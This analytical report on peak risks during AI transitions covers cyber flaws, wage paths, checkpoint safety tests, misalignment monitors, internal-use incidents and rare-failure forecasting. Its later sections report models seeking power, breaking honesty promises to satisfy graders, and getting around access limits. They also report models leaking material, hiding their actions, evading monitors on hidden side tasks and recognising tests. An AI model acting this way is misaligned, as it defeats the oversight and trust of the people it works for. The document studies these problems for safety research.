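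In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at attacking software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one of the company's tests, an earlier model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, though against a version of the browser that lacked some of its usual defences.

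Carlini and co-authors still expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, because they can use such models to remove flaws before releasing new code. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers too, but they are now an important defensive tool. In the short run, however, attackers could have the advantage.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a program contains 1,000 old flaws that nobody could find without a new model. Defenders get the model first, and the program's developers fix 40 flaws a month. If attackers get an equally good model three months later, they can use the 880 flaws that remain. The hazard jumps from almost nothing to its peak, then declines for 22 months as the fixes continue. The number of flaws falls throughout, so anyone who tracked only that number would see steady improvement.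 With a head start of ten months, the peak would be 600 flaws. With the same ten months and 100 fixes a month, developers would fix every flaw by the time attackers got their model, and there would be no peak.

This is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* predicted that similar capabilities would be widely accessible within months, so the company expected the head start to be short.

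The danger could also last longer than in the example. A fix protects only the people who install it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini's team says that turning a fix into an attack used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, and that Mythos Preview does it much faster without help. Each stronger model may find flaws that the previous one missed, and programmers who use AI to write more code may add new ones.

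The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a different reason for expecting attackers to gain first. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the reasoning of Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs. He argues that an attack is easy to automate because it either works or fails, and that the attacker loses little when an attempt fails. Defenders can't tell as clearly whether they have succeeded, and they work on systems that people are using. A faulty fix can take down a company's network just as an attack can, so a person has to weigh each step.

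This disadvantage would remain even after developers had fixed all the old flaws. It would end only when someone made automated defence safe enough to trust, which Chismon considers an unsolved problem. The NCSC still believes that defenders will keep a structural advantage, because they can monitor and change their own systems. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the NCSC also says this advantage "is not a given."

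Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its models look powerful. The security expert Bruce Schneier called its announcement "very much a PR play" (Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*). But other companies' figures from later in the year suggest that AI was finding far more flaws.

### Flaws, fixes and attacks in 2026

By mid-November, more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, 2026, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*).

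Fixes have not always kept up. In April, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) gives VulnCheck's later count from Anthropic's public list. It had 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to developers, so about 4 percent were fixed. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the April figure includes flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported.

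Attackers ignore most flaws, and the share they exploit stayed near 1.4 percent. If that share is right for both years, the number of exploited flaws has doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to 1,400 of the later year's 100,000. The number could still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws that became public in the autumn. It is also a poor measure of harm, since one flaw in a popular program can lead to more break-ins than a hundred obscure ones.

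In late September and again in early November, Martin reported that the surge in flaws had not brought a matching rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) then reports that the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September on November 24. The earlier and later statements may be based on different measures, and some of the AI-assisted attacks may have replaced ones that people would have carried out by hand. Even so, the sequence suggests that attacks can increase for weeks before a national agency confirms the increase.

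Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, 2026, *Double Trouble*). That is a rise from fewer than 7 a day to about 52. Observers suspect that AI played a part in many of these breaches, but the count cannot confirm this because it includes breaches with and without AI. A single break-in at a shared supplier could also lead many companies to file reports.

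The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that their tools are noisy enough for defenders to detect easily for now. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency has seen. These findings fit the NCSC's earlier forecast that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes, and its judgement in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will probably make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

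But precautions help only if organisations take them. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, complains that organisations have spent decades "doing tech on the cheap," for example by running systems that their makers no longer support.

An emergency in October shows that a dangerous moment can pass with little visible damage. On October 21, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, released urgent fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models (*PHP rushes out emergency patches*, The Next Web, 2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, TechTarget, 2026). By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass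 exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, SC Media UK, 2026).

This episode would barely show up in a yearly count of successful attacks, although the hazard was probably far above normal for several days. We also can't tell whether the damage stayed small because the flaws were hard to exploit at scale or because so many people reacted quickly.

### How wages can rise and then collapse

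*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks that differ in complexity. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time. Automation pushes wages up by increasing output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also pushes them down by crowding workers into fewer tasks.

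With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, the wage is

w = 0.5(1 − Φ)² / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]²,

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do and K is the amount of capital, which starts at 4.6. The formula applies until Φ reaches K/(1 + K). From then on, so few tasks need people that some workers have to do jobs that machines could do equally well, and the wage is only 0.5, the same as the return on a unit of capital. The table shows what happens if the amount of capital never changes.

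| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 61% (the starting value) | 2.14 | 1.40 |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 |

Output rises by 31 percent while the wage falls by 64 percent. More capital would help workers by making labour scarce again. If capital had doubled by the time machines could do 82 percent of tasks, the wage would be 1.44, slightly higher than at the start. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment.

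If some tasks always remain for people, long-run wages depend on how fast those tasks shrink as a share of all tasks. With the same values, wages eventually grow by 2 percent a year if the share shrinks by 1 percent a year, and by 18 percent if it shrinks by 9 percent. If the share shrinks faster than 9 percent a year, wage growth slows, and if it shrinks faster than 18 percent, investment can't keep up and wages collapse. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people invest.

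Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1 percent a year | Grow by about 2 percent a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | None after year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Full automation in 5 years | None after year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Some always remain | Collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

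The last three scenarios have the same lowest wage, 0.5, but different endpoints. In year six, workers in the last two would earn the same low wage, although the loss is permanent in one and temporary in the other. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) recommends adaptive economic policy because the scenarios differ so much.

Wages may give little warning before they collapse. In another of Korinek and Suh's examples, capital is more plentiful and tasks are harder to substitute for one another. Wages are still near their peak when machines can do 83 percent of tasks, but are about 85 percent lower by the time machines can do 91 percent.

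The model's typical household both works and owns capital, so its income can grow even while its wage collapses, but many real workers own little capital. The model also assumes that everyone who wants a job has one, so the damage appears as low pay and never as unemployment. The basic version ignores AI's effect on research, which would raise wages. But if scarce minerals limit growth, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario.

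### Engels' pause

Britain's industrial revolution is a common historical comparison for an AI transition. In 1845, Friedrich Engels described how English workers lived in misery while industrialists grew rich. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) finds that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

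By Allen's figures, average wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830, which is much of a working life. Someone who compared only 1780 with 1900 would miss this and conclude that workers had shared in most of the growth, because output per worker rose by 177 percent over that period and wages by 150 percent. The maximum drawdown in wages would also reveal little of the problem, because wages stagnated without falling.

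Allen's explanation resembles the race Korinek and Suh describe. New technology increased the demand for capital, and the profit rate rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent. Owners invested part of their profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, considers the period a poor precedent for AI. In newer data, output per worker rose by 16 percent and wages by 12 percent between 1770 and 1820, a much smaller gap than Allen's. Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from 56 percent in 1800 to 44 percent in 1860, but Crafts estimates that it rose to 60 percent. Part of the disagreement is about prices, because Crafts calculates labour's share by measuring wages against the price of what Britain produced. British exports such as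 cotton cloth became cheaper faster than the things workers bought, so wages rose more by this measure than against the cost of living.

In this account, the main problem was that productivity grew by less than 0.4 percent a year before 1830, while the population grew quickly. That is very different from the rapid automation people fear from AI. However, Crafts finds that living standards lagged behind output for part of the period. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose 1.6 times as much as the purchasing power of wages, and the gap became small again only around 1850.

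### American jobs in late 2026

The American labour market has weakened but not collapsed. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, while hiring stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000 (HRD America, 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*).

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026). There are now 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The report attributes this gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

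The unemployment rate can miss this kind of harm, because a graduate who wanted an office job but works in a shop counts as employed. Starting work during a slump can also hold back a graduate's career long after hiring recovers.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Fortune, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, out of well over a million layoffs nationwide in a typical month. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. These jobs offset the layoffs in the national total, but few are likely to go to the office workers who were laid off.

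It is hard to say how much of the white-collar gap is due to AI. The figure of 1.5 million assumes that the earlier trend would otherwise have continued. But many companies hired heavily after the first year of the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, which could also explain a slump that began in 2023, when AI could do much less office work than it can now. Goldman's count may be too high because companies with weak sales may prefer to blame AI for their layoffs, or too low because others may use AI instead of replacing people who leave and never announce a layoff.

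### Judging a path before it ends

The largest fall so far is a lower limit on the largest fall of the whole transition. Nobody can identify a trough until the recovery has begun, and even then a later fall may go deeper. People can also mistake a long bad period for the final outcome. Allen notes that Ricardo, Malthus and Marx all expected real wages to stay constant as capitalism developed, but British wages more than doubled in the second half of the nineteenth century.

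Good news about jobs is just as hard to interpret. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation in 20 years, wages rise slightly before they collapse. Low unemployment and steady wages in 2026 would therefore be consistent with both that scenario and business as usual. They would be evidence mainly against the fastest scenarios, and only if the transition to full automation had begun several years earlier.

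The cyberattacks seen so far may be a poor guide to later ones because attackers' tools are improving. On December 1, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned all organisations to reconsider their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, even though nobody had planted a flaw in it. The attackers in the NCSC's November report relied on familiar weaknesses and often on cheap open models. If they gain these stronger abilities before most organisations improve their basic security, the damage could be much worse than this autumn's.

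Some measures could give earlier warning than total losses from cyberattacks or the unemployment rate. Security agencies could track how many serious flaws remain unfixed on systems in use, and how soon attacks follow the release of a fix. Labour statisticians could track how many young people get their first job in occupations where AI can do much of the work. These measures would not show how deep the worst point will be.

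## Safety tests during training and before internal use

Companies usually publish safety results for the version of a model they release. Training also produces many earlier versions, and a developer may use some of them on its own systems for weeks before release. Here the worst point is the version of a model, or the moment in its development, that is most likely to cause harm, and it need not be the released version.

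A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Further training turns it into an assistant, often in three stages. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the model more likely to give the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems. A program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each small adjustment to the model is called a step. Along the way, developers save copies called checkpoints, each of which is a complete model that someone could test or use.

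### Sixteen checkpoints of one model

There is an old argument that reinforcement learning could make models more dangerous. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no risk of a shutdown, so training that rewards success might encourage a model to seek power. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model. Its developer, the research institute Ai2, has published checkpoints from all three stages.

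Sixteen checkpoints responded to the same 76 scenarios. In one scenario, the model is organizing a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and it has to explain its plans, including any steps that people may not notice. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of power-seeking, such as deceiving people, avoiding shutdown or making copies of itself. The table shows the share of answers that scored at least 0.5.

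| Checkpoint | Power-seeking answers | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 25% | 16 to 36% |
| After preference training | 38% | 28 to 49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38% | 28 to 50% |
| Step 75 | 41% | 29 to 51% |
| Step 100 | 37% | 26 to 49% |
| Step 125 | 36% | 25 to 46% |
| Step 175 | 34% | 24 to 45% |
| Step 200 | 46% | 34 to 58% |
| Step 275 | 38% | 28 to 49% |
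| Step 350 | 37% | 26 to 47% |
| Step 450 | 36% | 25 to 46% |
| Step 600 | 32% | 22 to 43% |
| Step 800 | 22% | 13 to 32% |
| Step 1,050 | 18% | 11 to 28% |
| Step 1,375 | 17% | 9 to 25% |
| Final model | 12% | 5 to 20% |

Someone who tested only the first and last of these versions would conclude that the rate had halved, and miss the long period when it was higher than at either end. Alparslan and colleagues could compare only the first and last versions of a larger model, OLMo-3-32B-Think. Its rate fell from 36 percent after supervised training to 22 percent in the final version, but it may have risen before it fell.

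### Why the highest score overstates the peak

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true rate of 38 percent, and someone tests each of them on 76 questions. Each result would typically be off by 5 or 6 points. By chance, the highest of the ten would be about 46 or 47 percent on average, so a researcher who reported it as the peak would overstate the true rate by more than 8 points on average. This bias grows with the number of checkpoints and shrinks with the number of questions. With a hundred times as many questions, it would be a tenth as large.

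OLMo's results look a lot like this example. The ten checkpoints from the end of preference training to step 450 average 38 percent, with a maximum of 46. A plateau fits these data about as well as a spike at step 200, so they give little reason to believe in the spike. All the checkpoints answered the same questions, which probably makes their errors more alike than in the example and the bias smaller, so part of the spike may be real. Steps 175, 200 and 275 together average 39 percent. The simplest way to settle the matter would be to test step 200 again on new questions, because any luck in the first score would not carry over to the second.

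The plateau also begins before reinforcement learning. The rate was 38 percent after preference training, and the nine reinforcement learning checkpoints up to step 450 have the same average. If anything raised the rate, it was probably preference training, but the increase could also be chance. Between the supervised and preference-trained versions, 18 answers became power-seeking and 8 stopped being so, and 26 coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 8 percent of the time. All ten checkpoints on the plateau scored higher than the supervised version, but these comparisons are not independent. If the supervised version scored low by chance, that error affects all ten.

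The evidence for the fall at the end is much stronger. The interval for the final model does not overlap with the one for preference training or the one for step 200. Nobody chose the final model for its low score, so its score also lacks the selection bias that comes from picking the highest of several scores.

That bias can also make a model look safer than it is. *SafeBranch* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely in simulated physical settings, chooses the checkpoint with the best safety score on 32 tasks and then reports its results on the same 32 tasks, so some of that checkpoint's advantage is probably luck. Small, temporary rises in unsafe behavior during other training runs may also be due to chance. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the rate of unsafe answers rose from 18.3 percent at the first checkpoint to 21.4 percent at the second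 and had fallen to 16.3 percent by the fifth, but this was a single exploratory run.

### Whether the judge was right

All the figures in the table come from one judge. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same answers. The two judges agreed on 69 percent of answers on average, 88 percent for the final model, and only 55 percent at step 200.

The second judge, Gemini, may provide even weaker support than these numbers indicate. GPT-4o flagged 46 percent of the answers at step 200, so a judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with it on the other 54 percent. Such a judge would have agreed on 75 percent of answers after supervised training and 88 percent for the final model, which are exactly the published figures. At most of the other checkpoints, agreement is within one answer of what it would be if Gemini had flagged nothing. Gemini apparently flagged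 hardly any answers as power-seeking at any stage. If so, the high agreement at the end does not confirm that power-seeking fell, and the whole curve depends on how GPT-4o classifies power-seeking.

The length limit is another possible problem. The researchers cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and OLMo-3-7B-Think reasons in writing before it answers. If later checkpoints reason for longer, more of their answers would be cut off before they reached a plan, and the measured rate would fall without any change in behaviour.

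A lower rate could also mean that the model has stopped expressing such plans without becoming less inclined to follow them, a possibility that Alparslan and colleagues leave open. Some evidence from another model suggests that the difference matters. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late checkpoint from OpenAI's training of its model o3, both without safety training. The researchers used invented documents to teach each checkpoint what its graders reward, then measured how often it broke an explicit promise of honesty to finish a coding task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time with documents in which graders reward finished tasks, and 9 percent of the time with documents in which they reward honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents brought the rate well below its starting level. In a test, the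 late checkpoint could therefore look much better or much worse than the early one, depending on what it had learned about its graders.

### When the worst version comes last

Sometimes a model gets worse as training goes on. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as power, honesty and violence, and another model scored the completions.

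Only 2 of the 12 models became clearly worse in both of their training runs. Both were among the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Three others became worse in one run. The problem usually appeared after a model had learned most of the coding task, with an average of 93 percent learned by the last checkpoint before it. In one run, the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, behaved almost the same as the secure copy until step 8 of 40, then got sharply worse.

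"Late" here refers to how much the model has learned. Measured in steps, the last clean checkpoint came about halfway through training on average. The deterioration may also have begun somewhat earlier than it seems, because Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as clean if its difference from the secure copy was not statistically significant. A test with more questions might have found smaller differences at earlier checkpoints.

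They advise stopping training early, which would have avoided the problem in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90 percent of the coding skill. This would have been bad advice for OLMo, because a developer who stopped at step 200 would have kept a version from the plateau instead of the much better final one. Stopping early also fails for some harmful data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, after learning only about 39 percent of the task on average. No early checkpoint combined good behaviour with most of the skill, perhaps because the medical advice was so close to what the sentences tested.

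These results don't contradict OLMo's, because Schreiber and Goldstein deliberately chose harmful training data, whereas OLMo's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in subjects like maths. Earlier training also matters. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning of this kind can strengthen only behaviour that a model already produces. Earlier safety training makes harmful attempts rare, so there is less harmful behaviour to reinforce. In one of the paper's environments, two models without that safety training learned to exploit users harmfully, while some models of the same size with it hardly did. A developer therefore can't assume that the worst checkpoint comes in the middle or at the end of training, and has to test throughout.

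### Monitoring every checkpoint

Thorough behavioural tests are expensive, so developers may run them at only a few checkpoints and miss a brief period of bad behaviour in between. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests a cheaper method that examines a model's internal activity instead of its answers.

They begin with seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For harmlessness, they record the activity inside the model once with instructions to be safe and responsible, and once with instructions that remove all safety limits. The average difference gives a direction for that trait. Then, every ten training steps, they give the model 115 neutral prompts and measure how far its activity has moved in each of the seven directions. A statistical model turns these seven numbers into a predicted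 rate of misaligned answers, and raises an alarm if the prediction is above 6 percent.

In a test on 468 checkpoints from 36 training runs, using training data it had not seen before, the monitor missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms for 2.0 percent of the safe ones. These figures slightly overstate its accuracy, because neighbouring checkpoints in the same run are so similar that they hardly count as separate tests. Counting runs is more informative. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised the alarm at or before the point where the model's answers crossed the 6 percent line, but it failed to warn in time in the other four.

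That would be good enough for deciding when to run fuller tests, as Nghiem and colleagues propose, but not for replacing those tests. The main results are for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than those Schreiber and Goldstein found most vulnerable to insecure code. The study covers only supervised training, and the monitor may need recalibrating for a different model or training method. Because it learns from known examples of misaligned answers, it might not detect a new kind of misbehaviour.

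### Claude Mythos Preview inside Anthropic

A bad checkpoint is dangerous mainly while its developer is using it on internal systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company withheld from the public because of its hacking ability, describes such a period in unusual detail.

The card calls Mythos Preview "exceptionally well aligned in its average-case behavior" and, by almost every measure, the best-aligned model Anthropic had released. It also says the model probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any the company had released. Anthropic compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Mythos Preview could do more damage when it misbehaved, and staff gave it more access and less supervision because it was reliable. For example, a model that fails half as often but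 does ten times as much unsupervised work will have five times as many failures in total.

Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. In the most serious ones, the model got around restrictions on its access, made internal material public, or shut down other people's work. In rare cases it then tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish tasks users had given it and had no hidden goal. Nearly all the incidents, including all the most severe, involved earlier versions. Anthropic changed the training several times in response, and says the final version is much better but may still have the problem to some degree.

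On this evidence, the released version was not the worst one, but staff had used the earlier versions for longer by the time the card appeared, and Anthropic does not give incidents per hour of use for each version. The company reports that its monitoring of coding sessions found clear cover-ups by earlier versions, at a rate below one in a million, and none by the final version. With a rate that low, finding none is weak evidence unless the final version had run a very large number of sessions.

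### What a 24-hour test missed

With previous models, Anthropic had allowed internal use as soon as the tests run during training looked good enough. Mythos Preview's abilities worried the company, so it added a 24-hour period in which only a small group could use the first version intended for internal work, and nobody could connect it to the company's coding tools.

During that time, staff ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They tested the model in automatically generated scenarios, and repeated these tests while suppressing internal signs that it recognized a test. They looked for deliberate underperformance and replayed a week of real requests from the company's programmers. They also tried to persuade the model to steal its own parameters, but it refused. They found no evidence of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Internal use began on February 24, six weeks before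 the system card appeared.

The test found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes misrepresented its own work. But the test missed the most concerning behaviours, which were discovered only by monitoring later internal use. Anthropic gives several reasons. The worst behaviour tended to occur in long working sessions, which are hard to imitate, and was too rare for a short test to show reliably. A small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of tasks that the whole company would give the model. The 24-hour limit also led staff to concentrate on the most obvious failures.

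Even earlier, in about 0.05 percent of the training episodes that Anthropic reviewed, the model had tried to get around limits on its internet access to find a shortcut, and it had succeeded in about 0.01 percent. The company noticed this kind of behaviour during training but could not tell whether it would carry over to real work. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the system card, Anthropic rates the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models." The company admits to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and says that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

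Anthropic still considers the 24-hour test worthwhile and plans to repeat it with improvements. That seems right, because a day's delay does little harm and the test could catch a model with blatant problems. But the test is a poor basis for giving a model wide access the next day. A developer could instead extend access in stages and monitor each one closely. This would add some of the variety that the small group lacked and limit the damage from any one failure.

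Later models may also be harder to test. In about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company found awareness of a test had shaped one of Mythos 5.2's choices in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. The 29 percent figure is not directly comparable with the others because it counts any suspicion, including suspicion that did not affect a choice. cheema criticises the company for not estimating how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody can say how much worse the model might behave in ordinary work.

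### Which version the rules cover

Anthropic reports dangerous abilities and dangerous behaviour differently. To estimate the most that Mythos Preview could do to help make chemical or biological weapons, it ran automated tests on several versions of the model and reported the highest score on each test. The highest score is biased upwards, as with OLMo, but overestimating a dangerous ability is the more cautious error. Most other results in the card, including most of those on behaviour, come from the final version unless the text says otherwise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published in June, also generally reports results from final versions. Readers can therefore learn roughly how capable the most capable version was, but they can't tell from these cards how bad behaviour got in any version.

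Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, depends mainly on published reports. According to the April card, Anthropic must regularly publish a Risk Report on all its models and a further discussion when it releases a significantly more capable model. Neither requirement makes it publish anything when an unfinished model first goes into internal use. Anthropic has revised the policy three times since that card, and the latest version, 3.4, took effect in July.

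The company's practice has moved further towards covering internal models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on reviews before internal deployment and assesses an unreleased model, "Model 2," alongside Mythos 5. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that staff were already using Model 2 heavily, and that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low."

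Outside checks tend to come later or to cover less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it on the report alone. METR (2026) also examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. It published its observations from September 23 on November 9. They concern how well the model can do AI research, which is weak evidence of whether it misbehaves.

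The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering a model's whole life. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the European market, and run lighter tests at other points throughout its life. Each company proposes these points itself, based on, for example, the amount of computing power used in training, the stage of development or the number of people with access. The rule's value therefore depends on whether a company tests the model just before staff first give it broad access to internal systems. A company that chose its points only by computing power could miss that moment.

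More testing also creates some danger. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Testers have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, so safety tests may be the riskiest part of development for some models.

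## Averages, rare failures and long sessions

A typical safety score is an average. Testers give a model a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, collect one answer to each, and report the share that were harmful. Two harmful answers to 1,000 prompts make a score of 0.2 percent, which fairly describes how the model behaves on an average test prompt. The worst point, here meaning the most harmful thing the model does in all the time people use it, also depends on how many requests they send, how bad the rare failures are, and whether failures come in clusters.

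A good test score can be misleading simply because a system handles so many requests. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance per request, the chance that it happens at least once in a million independent requests is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 percent. The largest services handle billions of requests a day, so they would have thousands of such failures daily. A test with 1,000 prompts would almost certainly find none, and a perfect result would rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To rule out rates above one in a million, testers would need about three million prompts without a failure.

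### One large cost or many small ones

An average can also be the same for one disaster and many small harms. A system that is harmless 99 times out of 100 and does 100 units of damage the other time has the same average as a system that does 1 unit of damage every time.

| Measure | Harmless 99 times, costs 100 once | Costs 1 every time |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| Highest cost at any step | 100 | 1 |
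| Mean of the worst 5 percent | 20 | 1 |
| Mean of the worst 1 percent | 100 | 1 |

A rule that limits average harm can't separate the two systems, because the first system's 99 harmless uses offset its one harmful use. A rule that limits harm at every step to 10 does separate them, since the first system breaks it and the second never does. The mean of the worst few percent lies between these two measures. For the first system, the worst 5 of the 100 uses have harms of 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 20. Goldberg and Mahmoud's risk measure for drawdowns applies the same idea to whole paths.

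Which measure to use depends on whether people can repair the damage. If the harm is wasted time, a hundred losses of 1 are about as bad as a single loss of 100, and the average is good enough. If a loss of 100 means a destroyed database or a death, that loss matters most, and the average hides it.

None of these measures helps if the test misses the rare failure. If the first system has an independent 1 percent chance of failing on each use, 37 percent of tests with 100 uses will include no failures. In those tests, every entry in the first system's column would be zero.

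### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small test

Developers can learn more from a small test by repeating each prompt. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt might lead to 999 refusals and one harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt with a 0.1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer will usually pass an ordinary test, but it is far more dangerous than a prompt with no chance of producing one.

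The method first estimates the elicitation probability of every prompt in a small test. It then measures how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases, since a larger set is more likely to include an unusually effective prompt. Finally, it extrapolates this growth to the much larger number of prompts that users will send.

The extension relies on a regular pattern. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, approximately,

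−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −ln Q by the same factor. In this example with invented numbers, the factor is three quarters:

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | −ln Q | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.21 | Test |
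| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.91 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | 5.18 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | 3.89 | Forecast |

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples, is the reason to expect such a pattern. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, then check whether the resulting forecasts are accurate.

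For the main check, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing power, they mostly measured the chance that a prompt would produce one specific harmful sentence, rather than any harmful answer.

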